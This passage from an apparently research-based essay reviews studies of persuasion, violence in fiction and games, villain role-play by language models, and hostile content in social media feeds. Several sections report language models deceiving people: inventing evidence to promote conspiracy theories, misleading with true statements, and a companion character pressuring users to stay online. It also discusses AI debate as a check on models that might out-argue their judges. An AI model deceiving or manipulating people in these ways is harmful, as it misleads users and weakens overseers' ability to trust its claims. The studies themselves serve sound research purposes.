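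A persuader therefore gains little from either accuracy or inaccuracy, which leaves developers room to improve accuracy. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a persuasion experiment on 60 issues in which 95.7% of the chatbot's 12,681 claims scored above 50 for accuracy. Every claim scored above 50 in about three-quarters of the conversations. However, the chatbot made only about two claims per message, so it didn't have to come up with as many new claims as the models in the most persuasive conditions.

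### Persuaders that must tell the truth

Political questions rarely have one correct answer, so a persuader on either side can usually find true things to say. That is harder when arguing for a conspiracy theory. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Participants rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after a model argued for or against it. Fact-checking software classified 91% of the theories as false.

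In one experiment, the researchers allowed GPT-4o to lie. In another, they told it to persuade but to "always use accurate and truthful arguments."

| | Lying allowed | True claims only |
|---|---|---|
| Change in belief when arguing for the theory | +11.9 | +4.6 |
| Change in belief when arguing against it | −12.9 | −11.0 |
| Clearly false claims when arguing for it | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| Clearly false claims when arguing against it | 4.5% | 4.0% |

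When the model was allowed to lie, it was about as good at spreading the theories as at debunking them. Instructing it to tell the truth made it about two-thirds less effective at spreading them. It also became slightly less effective at debunking them, but that difference could be due to chance. The two experiments used separately recruited participants, so the comparison between them is less reliable than the comparison within each.

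Part of the drop came from the 14.8% of conversations in which the model didn't promote the theory, although the researchers had told it to. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations, where the model often began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. In the other conversations, it kept 64% of its earlier effect, or about 7.6 points. By this estimate, roughly three-fifths of the total drop came from weaker arguments and the rest from the model not promoting the theory.

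The 64% may overestimate what a truthful persuader can achieve for a false conclusion. The model probably continued more often when the theory had some suggestive facts in its favour, and a truthful persuader can argue for those theories most easily.

How much persuasiveness a model loses by staying accurate therefore depends on the conclusion it argues for. Debunkers lose little when they can't invent claims, because they have plenty of true ones, but a persuader with a false conclusion runs short of good true claims. In the vector model, the angle between persuasion and falsehood is wide for debunking and narrower for arguing a false conclusion. Few people would regret this trade-off, since the lost persuasion was towards something false.

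### True claims that mislead

Even under the truth instruction, the model raised belief in the theories by 4.6 points. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. For example, a chatbot arguing that a vaccine is part of a plot could truthfully report that a government once secretly experimented on patients, and let the listener draw the conclusion. A program that checks each claim separately would find nothing wrong.

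Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, seems to work well. In the experiment where Costello and colleagues allowed the model to lie, the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 11.5 points, almost the same as the average of 11.9. The truth instruction therefore probably did more than remove false claims. It may have led the model to add context or present suspicions less forcefully.

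*Machine Bullshit* (2025), which borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech indifferent to truth, reports that training on human feedback made paltering more frequent and more harmful. A developer who penalises only false claims may find that the model misleads people just as effectively with true ones. The accuracy score would then suggest that persuasion had been separated from harm, even though people were left with nearly as many false beliefs. El-Sayed and colleagues' ranking has a similar weakness in this setting, since it places cherry-picking below deception even though either can leave people with the same false belief.

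Costello and colleagues also tested four leading models released between July 2025 and early 2026 and told all of them they could invent evidence.

| Model | Change in belief when told to argue for the theory | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21.4% of conversations and argued against it in most of the rest. Not promoting the theory safeguards the conclusion as well as the individual claims, so this safeguard is harder to get around by paltering. Of the three models that mostly did as the researchers asked, the one that made the fewest false claims was the most persuasive. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but this result doesn't support the idea that persuasion depends on lying.

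### What an opponent changes

All these persuaders worked alone, and arguing for the truth gave them little advantage. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions that have a definite answer, mostly in physics and probability. Students answered the questions and then discussed some of them with GPT-4.5, which argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned. In the final conversation of the first experiment, GPT-4.5 always disagreed with the student. It persuaded the student 82% of the time when its answer was false and 76% when it was true, a difference that could be due to chance.

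The final conversations used questions that the students had little confidence in answering. Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that true answers had an advantage only when people were already very sure of their own answers. They also found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

Aristotle was thinking of courts and assemblies, where somebody argues the other side. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, recreated that situation with questions about science fiction stories. Two copies of a model read a story and argued for different answers over three rounds before a judge, either a person or another model, who hadn't read it. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked quotations as verified if they matched the text. For comparison, other judges questioned a single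 adviser, who was assigned to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half.

| Judge's help | Human judges correct | Model judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues then made the persuaders more persuasive, mainly by best-of-n selection, which picks the highest-scoring of up to 16 arguments. The scorer had no access to the story and rated arguments only on how likely they were to convince the judge, so the process didn't reward accuracy. When the judges were models, greater persuasiveness made verdicts less accurate with advisers but more accurate with debaters.

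A little algebra shows why the opponent matters. Let t be the chance that a judge accepts a single adviser's answer when it is right, and f the chance when it is wrong. If the adviser is right half the time,

adviser's success rate = (t + f) / 2

judge's accuracy = (t + 1 − f) / 2.

Raising f makes the adviser more successful and the judge less accurate. Suppose selection raises t from 0.90 to 0.95 and f from 0.50 to 0.70. The adviser's success rate rises from 70% to 82.5%, while the judge's accuracy falls from 70% to 62.5%. If the adviser always convinces the judge, the judge's accuracy is 50%.

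In a debate, the judge has to reject one answer to accept the other. Her accuracy is therefore the share of debates won by the side with the right answer, and extra skill on both sides cancels out unless it helps one side more. Khan and colleagues measured skill with Elo ratings, which chess players also use. If a debater's rating is d points higher with the right answer than with the wrong one, the right answer should win against an identical opponent with probability

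1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and 200 points gives 76%, about what the model judges achieved with the strongest debaters. The lead grew as the models became more persuasive, probably because a debater with the right answer can quote the passage that its opponent left out. A single adviser can leave out the same passage, and the judge won't see it without happening to ask the right question. Human judges who chose the wrong answer with a single adviser had most often failed to draw out the key quotations.

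In a debate, the opponent changes which claims selection for persuasiveness rewards. A false or one-sided claim that would convince a judge on its own may lose once someone answers it. This applies to paltering (misleading with true statements) as well as lying, because the opponent can supply the missing context.

The result depends on evidence the judge can trust. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way to tell. The main difference between their debaters and judges was also that the debaters had read the text. A model that reasons far better than its judge might win with an argument the judge can't follow, even when its opponent explains the flaw.

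### Later debate experiments

Debate has also helped people outside fiction. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after hearing a single adviser. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and didn't improve with a single adviser. The debate group in the 2026 study started about ten points behind the single-adviser group, so some of its gain may be recovery from an unusually low starting score.

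The evidence on weaker model judges is mixed. The same paper reports no benefit for them, while *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a benefit on questions with checkable answers. It also notes that debate had a smaller advantage over a single adviser in earlier tests on mathematics, coding and logic than in the tests with hidden texts. That makes sense if the opponent helps mainly by revealing what the other side left out, because there is less to reveal when the judge can already see the whole problem.

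The comparison with a single adviser may also make debate look better than it is. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that an adviser assigned an answer will sometimes have to defend one it wouldn't have chosen. An ordinary chatbot picks its own answer and is usually right more than half the time, so a judge who trusted it might do well. But the comparison is realistic for advertisers and campaigners, who do assign their persuaders a position.

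The opposing case can also come later. After the conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues told participants that the model had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. In the experiment that used GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, belief in the theory then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. Participants learned of the deception at the same time as they heard the corrections, so some of the drop may reflect annoyance at being deceived.

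Debate gives developers a way to reward persuasive arguments without rewarding falsehoods, if the judge can check the evidence. It helps less when someone talks to a persuasive chatbot alone. A company that trains a model to win customers or votes has no reason to include an opponent in the conversation, so someone else would have to provide one.

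## Do suspense and vividness need violence and cruelty?

Unlike a persuader who misleads somebody by lying, a novelist doesn't kill anyone by describing a murder, so the harm in violent fiction comes from its effect on the audience, which may become distressed or more aggressive, or may come to admire the cruelty. Researchers have mostly studied aggression. Mathur and VanderWeele reanalysed conflicting meta-analyses of violent video games and found small but consistent increases in aggressive behaviour, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *More Common Ground Than Conflict in Video Game Data*. Critics suspect that publication bias accounts for at least the short-term effects.

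Producers usually defend violence by saying audiences love it. Violence often appears alongside things audiences enjoy, such as danger, action and high stakes, so the experiments have to separate it from these.

### What suspense requires

On the standard account, from the psychologists Ortony, Clore and Collins, suspense combines fear of a bad outcome, hope for a good one and uncertainty about which will happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Suspense* explains that suspense is greatest when the outcome is very uncertain and the stakes are very high. Suspense therefore needs something to be under threat, but it could be a job or a marriage as easily as a life.

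Dolf Zillmann, whose tea-spilling experiment appeared earlier, adds that the audience has to like the character in danger. Bartsch and Hartmann summarise his view that people enjoy a story most when good things happen to characters they like and bad things to those they dislike. He also thinks the distress of a suspenseful scene leaves viewers aroused, which makes their relief more intense if things turn out well. In this theory, the audience has to feel some distress, but the hero doesn't have to be injured. The villain has to come to a bad end, but an arrest may work as well as a shooting.

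Relief doesn't depend on violence either. In experiments with simulated races, suspense increased enjoyment through relief, and only when the participants' preferred racer won.

Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015), in *Suspense and Surprise*, define suspense without mentioning danger at all. In their model, a moment is suspenseful if the audience expects to learn a lot very soon. If p is the audience's current belief that things will end well, and p′ is its belief a moment later, then

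suspense = the variance of p′, which is the expected value of (p′ − p)².

Suppose readers think a violinist has an even chance of winning an audition. If the next page will announce the result, their belief will jump from 0.5 to either 0 or 1, so the variance of their next belief is 0.25. If the next page will only describe her lunch, the variance is 0, even though the result is just as uncertain. A stabbing at the next table would create suspense about the audition only if it might affect her chances.

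*Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (2021) tested this definition with a card game based on blackjack. The definition helped explain when players felt suspense, even though the game had no characters and nobody could get hurt.

Zillmann and Ely's group disagree about how suspenseful a story is when disaster looks almost certain. Zillmann thinks suspense is greatest when the audience is nearly sure that a liked character will suffer. In Ely's model, suspense is lower in such cases, because a 10% chance of escape gives a variance of only 0.09. If Zillmann is right, writers have more reason to make the danger look severe. Knobloch-Westerwick and Keplinger (2007) tested his view with invented news stories about a kidnapping and an unknown virus. Readers felt more suspense when a bad ending seemed likely, but they didn't like the stories better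 or show more interest in a sequel.

| Account of suspense | What creates it | Needs a threat? | Needs injury on the page or screen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ortony, Clore and Collins | Fear, hope and uncertainty | Yes | No |
| Zillmann | Probable disaster for a liked character | Yes | No |
| Smuts | A frustrated wish to affect what is about to happen | No | No |
| Ely, Frankel and Kamenica | Expecting to learn a lot soon | No | No |

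Injury can still contribute indirectly by making a threat believable. In Alfred Hitchcock's *Psycho*, Marion Crane chats with Norman Bates in a motel office shortly before he stabs her in the shower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the office scene is more suspenseful on a second viewing, when viewers know what he will do. Nobody gets hurt in that scene, but its suspense depends on knowing about the stabbing. A viewer who had only heard about the murder from a friend might feel the same suspense, so the film may not need to show it.

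### Cutting violence from films and television

Glenn Sparks, John Sherry and Graig Lubsen (2005) randomly assigned 134 students to watch either the original version of *The Fugitive* or one with about 11 minutes of violence cut. The 1993 thriller follows a doctor on the run after a court wrongly convicts him of murdering his wife. Purdue News' *Prof: Don't bank on violence in summer blockbusters to fill theaters* (2005) reports that the two groups enjoyed the film equally and rated its quality about the same. The cuts removed most of the injuries but kept the threat, because the doctor was still running for his freedom.

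With about 67 viewers per version, the experiment would have missed a difference of a third of a standard deviation about half the time. *The Fugitive* may also depend on its violence less than most films do. The researchers had trouble finding a film that would still make sense after the cuts, and Sparks suspects that one with a weaker story would lose more. But sometimes a film needs a violent scene only because it explains the plot, and a writer could explain the plot another way.

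For *The Role of Graphic and Sanitized Violence in the Enjoyment of Television Dramas*, Weaver and Wilson (2009) edited five programmes into three versions each. The Indiana Daily Student's *Television audiences might enjoy action over violence* (2010) lists the programmes as *The Sopranos*, *24*, *Kingpin*, *Oz* and *The Shield*. One version kept the graphic violence, another kept the action without the blood and gore, and the third removed the violence. More than 400 people each watched one of the 15 edits.

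After adjusting for how much action viewers perceived, Weaver and Wilson found that viewers enjoyed the non-violent version more than either violent one. This was true regardless of viewers' sex, aggressiveness or tendency to seek thrills.

The adjustment matters because cutting a fight also removes action. Suppose each point of perceived action adds 0.3 points of enjoyment, violence itself subtracts 0.4, and the violent version scores two points higher for action. Viewers will then enjoy the violent version 0.2 points more, even though the violence itself reduced their enjoyment. Deleting the fight will make the programme less enjoyable, but replacing it with an equally lively chase will make it more enjoyable. Weaver and Wilson's result is closer to the effect of replacing the fight. It is also less secure than a plain comparison of the three versions, because viewers who enjoyed a programme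 may have remembered it as livelier.

A better design varies action and violence separately. Weaver and other colleagues did this with 128 children aged 5 to 11 and found that violence didn't add to their enjoyment.

### Choosing violence and enjoying it

People may choose violent programmes and then not enjoy them much. Weaver (2006), in *Reconceptualizing Attraction to Media Violence*, argued that earlier findings looked contradictory partly because researchers had treated choosing and enjoying as the same thing. When his meta-analysis separated the two, violence had no significant effect on what people chose but reduced their enjoyment.

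A later experiment by Weaver and Matthew Kobach found that violence did attract viewers. Pacific Standard's *Television Violence Enticing, But Not Satisfying* reports that 191 students read descriptions of episodes from four dramas and picked one to watch. Some descriptions used words such as "stabbing" and "killing", and others euphemisms such as "tragic results". The researchers then randomly assigned each student to watch either the original episode or a version without the violent scenes, which was nearly five minutes shorter.

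The students were more likely to choose episodes with violent descriptions, but they enjoyed the non-violent cuts more, even when they had picked a violent description. Weaver and Kobach suggest that viewers treat violence as a sign that a programme will have other things they like, such as action or intense conflict.

However, the violent descriptions were also more specific. A reader who sees "stabbing" knows what happens, whereas "tragic results" could refer to almost anything. Students may have preferred the violent descriptions because they were clearer, in which case an equally concrete but harmless one, such as "she burns the will", might have attracted them just as well. A streaming service that learns only from what people choose can't distinguish a preference for violence from a preference for specific descriptions, so it will promote violence in either case.

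Rasul and Shin (2021) reached the opposite conclusion in *Morality, Technology, and Enjoyment*, which combined published experiments and found that violence increased enjoyment by 0.33 standard deviations. The *Fugitive* experiment was too small to rule out an effect of that size. But Rasul and Shin's main estimate assumes that all the experiments measured the same underlying effect, and the experiments on video games and on viewers' morality gave inconsistent results. Relying on published work may also have inflated the estimate, because journals prefer clear effects. And where an experiment compared different programmes instead of edits of the same one, the apparent effect of violence could have come from the action that accompanied it.

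The experiments that edited a single programme are therefore better evidence about what violence adds, and none found that it helped. But they are few and fairly small, and all used stories that were good enough to work after the cuts.

### The same game without the killing

In *The Motivating Role of Violence in Video Games*, Przybylski, Ryan and Rigby (2009) modified the shooting game *Half-Life 2* to make a violent version and one that replaced the violence, then randomly assigned 101 students to one of the two. In the violent version, armed opponents tried to hurt the player, who killed them in a very bloody way. In the nonviolent version, the same opponents tried to tag the player, who had a device that made them float gently into the air and evaporate.

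Both versions had the same pursuit and challenges, and the students enjoyed them about equally. They also felt equally skilful and free to act as they liked with either version. This substitution test suggests that the appeal lay mainly in the contest, although with about 50 players per version it could have missed a moderate difference.

Another experiment changed only the gore. Przybylski and colleagues gave 39 young men who regularly played video games a shooting game with either realistic blood or neon green wounds. Enjoyment didn't differ reliably, but an experiment this small could have detected only a large effect.

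The surveys were much larger. When 1,548 players rated their current favourite game, enjoyment had a correlation of −0.04 with violence, 0.40 with feeling free to act, and 0.35 with feeling competent. But players who dislike violence had presumably chosen favourites without it, so the survey couldn't show how much they would have disliked a violent game.

Players also differed in ways the averages don't show. In the *Half-Life 2* experiment, students with more aggressive personalities were more eager to play the violent version again, while less aggressive students preferred tag. In the experiment with the green wounds, aggressive players also tended to enjoy the bloodier version more than less aggressive players did. That pattern disappeared once the researchers accounted for how free and competent the players felt, so gore may have made the aggressive players feel more powerful.

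Van der Wal, Fikkers and Valkenburg (2019) cite similar evidence about television from a 2011 review by Weaver, in which boys and aggressive people watched more televised aggression. A studio could therefore probably remove the gore without disappointing its average player, but it might lose some of the players most attracted to violence. If violent games make people more aggressive, those players may also be the ones whose aggression matters most.

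### Are vivid messages more persuasive?

The psychologists Nisbett and Ross defined vivid information as emotionally interesting, concrete and easy to picture, and close to the audience in time, space or sensory experience. Describing an injury is an easy way to make writing vivid, but a description of somebody's kitchen can also meet all of these criteria.

*Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants and found that vivid messages changed attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations more than pallid ones, and intentions by 0.39. An effect of 0.31 means that the average person who saw the vivid message was more favourable than about 62% of those who saw the pallid one. Advertisers and campaigners generally assume that vivid messages persuade better, and these results support them more than the earlier laboratory evidence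 did. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed that evidence in 1982 and concluded that the effect was "weak if existent at all".

The true effect is probably smaller than Blondé and Girandola's estimate. They left out non-significant results when a paper didn't report the averages behind them, which removes some of the evidence that vividness doesn't work. They also compared only the highest level of vividness with the lowest when an experiment had several.

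Most of the vivid material they describe was harmless. Experimenters replaced text with a picture, a scientific diagram with a photograph, or neutral information with a testimonial. So vividness can persuade without cruelty, to the extent that it persuades at all. We would still need a comparison between a harmless vivid message and an equally vivid gruesome one to see whether the gore adds anything.

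Gore could even make a message less persuasive. *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments* argues that the effect of vividness depends on whether the information it brings to mind favours the message. A photograph of a wounded child might make people think about how their donation would help, or about how hopeless the war is. Vivid material can also distract people from the argument.

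People also overestimate how persuasive vividness is. Blondé and Girandola describe two experiments in which vivid messages seemed more persuasive to participants but didn't change their attitudes any more than plain ones did. If developers trained a reward model on people's opinions of which message was more persuasive, it could learn to favour shocking details even when they don't make a message more persuasive.

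### Fear appeals and reports of suicide

Fear appeals are messages meant to change people's behaviour by frightening them about a danger, as some anti-smoking advertisements do. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined 127 papers and found that these appeals affected attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. Some comparison groups received a less frightening message and others received none, so the figure partly reflects the effect of receiving any message. The appeals worked better when they included advice on what to do about the danger.

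Distress may be harder to separate from the target quality in an anti-smoking advertisement than in a thriller. If fear makes someone stop smoking, a reassuring advertisement won't work the same way. But fear requires a believable danger, which a doctor can explain without showing a diseased lung.

Vivid detail can do much more serious harm in reports of suicide, because vulnerable readers may imitate what they read. Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2010) compared 497 Austrian newspaper reports with suicide rates. Repeated coverage of the same suicide was associated with higher rates, while reports about people who had considered suicide but found a way to cope were associated with lower rates.

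This comparison can't show that the reports caused the changes, but later randomised experiments found that stories of hope and recovery slightly reduced suicidal thoughts among vulnerable people. A story about coping can also be gripping, since it has all that the standard account of suspense requires, namely a sympathetic person, a serious threat and an uncertain outcome. The Austrian study is evidence about the harm, but it didn't examine whether readers found such stories as interesting as the sensational ones, so it doesn't show what editors would give up by publishing them instead.

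### Can language models play villains?

Training a language model not to deceive or manipulate people may make it worse at writing characters who do. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Too Good to be Bad* with a benchmark called Moral RolePlay, which uses 800 characters from scenes in existing fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels. The levels range from paragons, such as Jean Valjean from *Les Misérables*, to villains, such as the sadistic young king Joffrey Baratheon.

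Each of 18 models received a character's description and the situation, along with an instruction to play the part as an expert actor. A language model then listed the ways in which the performance didn't fit the character and rated each from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The fidelity score was

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T,

where D is the sum of the ratings, M is the highest of them and T is the number of times the character speaks. A character who speaks six times and has two lapses, rated 3 and 2, scores 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 3.1.

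The last column below is the average number of negative traits, such as "cruel" or "selfish", in the characters' descriptions.

| Moral level | Average fidelity | Negative traits per character |
|---|---|---|
| Paragons | 3.21 | 0.01 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 | 0.4 |
| Egoists | 2.71 | 2.6 |
| Villains | 2.62 | 4.7 |

Fidelity fell at every step, and the largest drop by far was between flawed but good characters and egoists. Giving the models time to reason before answering didn't help them play villains, and changing the instruction from "you are" the character to "you are playing" the character made almost no difference.

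Part of the gap could come from the formula. Speaking four more times adds 0.6 points, roughly the difference between paragons and villains. The bonus exists because longer parts give a model more chances to make mistakes, but nobody knows whether it is the right size. If it is too large and paragons speak more than villains, it will exaggerate the gap.

### Is safety training the cause?

Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which teaches models to be honest and harmless. They note that the most heavily penalised villain traits included hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness, and that Anthropic's Claude models, which have a reputation for strong safety training, ranked between 10th and 16th for villains. The same models were at or near the top of Arena, a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by people's preferences.

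But the researchers didn't compare any model before and after safety training or measure how much each model had received. Several of their results are hard to explain this way.

Qwen3-Max (2.33) and DeepSeek-V3 (2.41) had the lowest scores for villains, below every Claude model. The Claude models' scores also didn't drop unusually far from flawed but good characters to egoists. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 0.48 points and Claude Opus 4.1 lost 0.45, close to the average of 0.43. Grok 4, which readily promoted conspiracy theories when Costello and colleagues allowed it to lie, lost 0.56.

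The number of negative traits doesn't match the fall in fidelity either. Egoists have about two more negative traits than flawed but good characters, and villains have about two more than egoists. If safety training made each such trait harder to portray, fidelity should fall by similar amounts between each pair. It fell by 0.43 points from flawed but good characters to egoists, but by only 0.09 from egoists to villains.

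Some good traits were just as difficult, including loyalty, which safety training gives a model no obvious reason to avoid. Loyal characters received an average penalty of 3.43 among paragons and 3.74 among villains, compared with 3.39 for manipulative villains.

A shortage of examples is another possible explanation, since only 2.6% of the characters in the source collection were villains. But egoists made up 27.5%, slightly more than paragons, so a shortage can't explain the largest fall if the models' training data had a similar mix.

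A selfish character may simply be harder to write. A character who manipulates a friend has to seem kind while pursuing a hidden aim, and the writer has to keep track of both. The scoring model may also have misjudged such characters, for instance by treating a villain's feigned kindness as a mistake. Yi and colleagues could check this by scoring the characters' original dialogue in the same way. If the villains scored lower than the heroes there too, part of the gap would come from the scoring.

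To test the effect of safety training directly, researchers could give copies of one model different amounts of it and compare their villains and heroes. If more training made the villains worse but not the heroes, Yi and colleagues would be right. Comparing successive versions of a model is less informative because developers change many things at once, but it shows that models can get better at villains. GLM-4.5 scored 2.55 for villains and GLM-4.6 scored 2.96, the best result of all. Unless its developers had cut back on safety training, the new version improved without giving up safety.

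### Depicting cruelty and committing it

In one scene, Maeve, a cunning fairy queen, tries to talk her way into the tower of Erawan, a suspicious king. GLM-4.6 wrote a tense exchange of smiles and veiled provocations. In Claude Opus 4.1's version, Maeve openly insulted the king, and he shoved her and threatened to send her home in pieces.

The second version is a worse portrayal of two schemers, and it contains more open hostility than the first. If safety training caused the change, it made the villains less convincing without making the scene less cruel.

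It also isn't clear that a subtle villain would have harmed anyone. Maeve manipulates only a fictional king, and a model can write her faithfully by depicting manipulation without endorsing or committing it. The model would endorse manipulation if the story presented her methods as admirable, and would commit it if it used them on the reader.

Role-play can blur this distinction. Suppose a user asks a companion chatbot to play a jealous lover, and the character threatens to hurt himself if the user logs off. The threat fits the character, but it may also keep a lonely user online. The same line in a novel would be harmless to most readers. A developer could allow the threat when one character makes it to another, but block it when a character makes it to the user.

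### Why model-written stories lack tension

*Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (Yufei Tian and colleagues, 2024) found that stories by language models were uniformly positive and lacked tension, while stories by people were more suspenseful and more varied in structure. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may do better.

Ely's definition may explain why cheerful stories lack suspense. If readers are 95% sure that everything will turn out well, the variance just before the ending is at most about 0.05, a fifth of what it would be with even odds. To create more suspense, the writer has to make failure plausible. The violinist's string could break, or her rival could play better.

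Tian and colleagues gave the models explicit guidance about narrative structure, including turning points and how the characters' fortunes rise and fall. They report that this improved the stories' diversity, suspense and emotional arousal by more than 40%. The guidance didn't call for violence, although a model could still have used a murder as its turning point.

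## Can a social media feed hold attention without hostile posts?

Users can leave a social media feed after any post, so platforms favour posts that keep them there. Critics have long suspected that many of these posts are hostile, whether they insult one person or express contempt for everyone who votes for the other party. Hostile posts may harm the people they attack, worsen readers' moods, or damage relations between political camps.

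Feeds are easier to experiment on than films because researchers can hide or reorder posts without the platform's help. They can do this by asking volunteers to install a browser extension, a small program that edits web pages.

### What Twitter's algorithm chose

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared two versions of the same people's feeds. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets the platform's algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in a mixed order.

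Earlier researchers found that angry tweets get more engagement, but users might follow angry people. The chronological feed controls for this because it shows what users would see from the accounts they chose. The table shows the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
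| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The algorithm's tweets also expressed more animosity towards political opponents (+0.24), and readers felt worse about their own opponents after reading them (−0.17). Readers wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. In Twitter's earlier internal experiments, people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it, so for political tweets, what held attention differed from what users said they valued.

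This establishes that engagement and hostility are linked, but the audit can't show that the hostility held anyone's attention. An angry tweet about a scandal may rank highly because people want to read about the scandal.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranked tweets by what users said they wanted. Each of a user's roughly 20 tweets scored 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user didn't want more like it. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the new feed. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, and fewer of its tweets attacked a political group. Almost all of the drop in attacks came from removing tweets that attacked the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common because users had said they wanted them.

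A feed based on what people say they value therefore still shows them the hostile posts they enjoy. That may be good enough if the harm is to the reader's mood, but it doesn't help the people those posts target.

Changing how the simulation broke ties worked better. With about 20 tweets per person and only three possible scores, many tweets tied, and the simulation had ordered them at random. When Milli and colleagues instead favoured tweets without animosity towards an opposing group, the feed became much less hostile and no longer leaned further towards the reader's own side. Stated preference didn't fall, since the tweets that changed places had the same score. A finer scale might have shown a drop, though, if readers slightly preferred the hostile tweets among those they had marked "yes". The researchers were also limited to a small pool of tweets, half of which Twitter had picked for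 engagement. A platform choosing from thousands might find more civil posts that people want just as much.

### Hiding the hostile posts

Removing hostile posts tests more directly whether hostility holds attention. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) did this in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, with 742 people who used Facebook, Twitter and YouTube on desktop computers. For two weeks, a browser extension only recorded what people did. Then, without notice, it hid toxic posts and comments from about half of them for six weeks.

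In this research, raters labelled a large collection of online comments, marking as toxic any that were rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people likely to leave a discussion. A classifier trained on those labels predicts what share of raters would call a new text toxic. The extension hid any post or comment with a predicted share above 30%. This removed about 7% of posts and comments and lowered the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%.

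People in the treated group spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook (about 9%) and 0.6 fewer on YouTube (about 7%), with no clear change on Twitter. They also saw 27% fewer advertisements on Facebook. When the researchers accounted for the correlation between one person's behaviour on different days, the fall in their overall index of engagement was significant only at the 10% level, instead of the usual 5%. The fall on Facebook alone was still significant at the 5% level.

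Hiding toxic posts also removed some harmless posts and comments. The extension hid a post together with its visible comments, and on Twitter it hid every later reply in a thread once one reply was toxic. People may have left earlier partly because conversations had gaps. The researchers answer that changing a feed doesn't automatically reduce the time people spend on it, since an earlier Facebook experiment cut posts from like-minded sources without affecting time spent. They also found that hiding toxic posts barely changed the mix of topics. Neither point rules out the possibility that the gaps drove some people away. A third group with randomly chosen posts hidden would have tested this directly.

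People also opened 24% fewer comment sections on Facebook and 13% fewer on Twitter, but there was no strong evidence that they liked or posted less. This fits the idea that people watch arguments they wouldn't want to endorse in public. The average toxicity of what they wrote fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, even though the extension left their own posts alone.

Most of the lost time went to other sites. The estimates for the three treated platforms, Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, add up to a loss of about 2.3 minutes a day. Participants spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 related websites where the extension hid nothing, mainly other social media such as Reddit.

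A company that hides hostile posts when its competitors don't may therefore face a trade-off that an entire industry wouldn't. That depends on why people went to other sites, which the experiment can't determine. If they just had a few minutes to fill, they would have used a site without hostile posts as readily as one with them, and each platform would lose less of its users' time if the same rule applied to all of them. If they were looking for the arguments they were missing, the platforms would lose that time altogether under such a rule.

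In a May 2026 revision, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues still report less time spent, fewer advertisements seen and a move to other platforms. They still conclude that platforms face a trade-off between curbing toxicity and increasing engagement.

### Why people click on an insult

The same team ran a second experiment to test whether hostility itself attracts people. They asked 4,120 Americans to transcribe the text of two mock Facebook posts. The first was the same for everyone, and the second came in a toxic or a milder version. One toxic post said the writer hated Black people, which the milder version changed to Mondays. The other used a swear word and called the reader a moron, while its milder version called the reader "very misguided".

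Each post linked to three comments, which were the same for the toxic and milder versions. Participants knew that opening the comments earned them nothing.

| | Hateful post compared with milder version | Profane post compared with milder version |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the comments | +9.4 percentage points | +2.8 points (could be chance) |
| Entertainment rating, out of 100 | 23.9, compared with 35.2 | 38.9, compared with 33.8 |
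| Payment wanted for transcribing 100 posts | +$0.62 | +$0.03 (could be chance) |

Overall, toxic posts made people 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an increase of about 18%. Nothing else on the page changed, so this is good evidence that something in the toxic wording drew the extra clicks. Participants in every group remembered the post's text about equally well, so it is unlikely that they clicked more just because they read the toxic posts more carefully.

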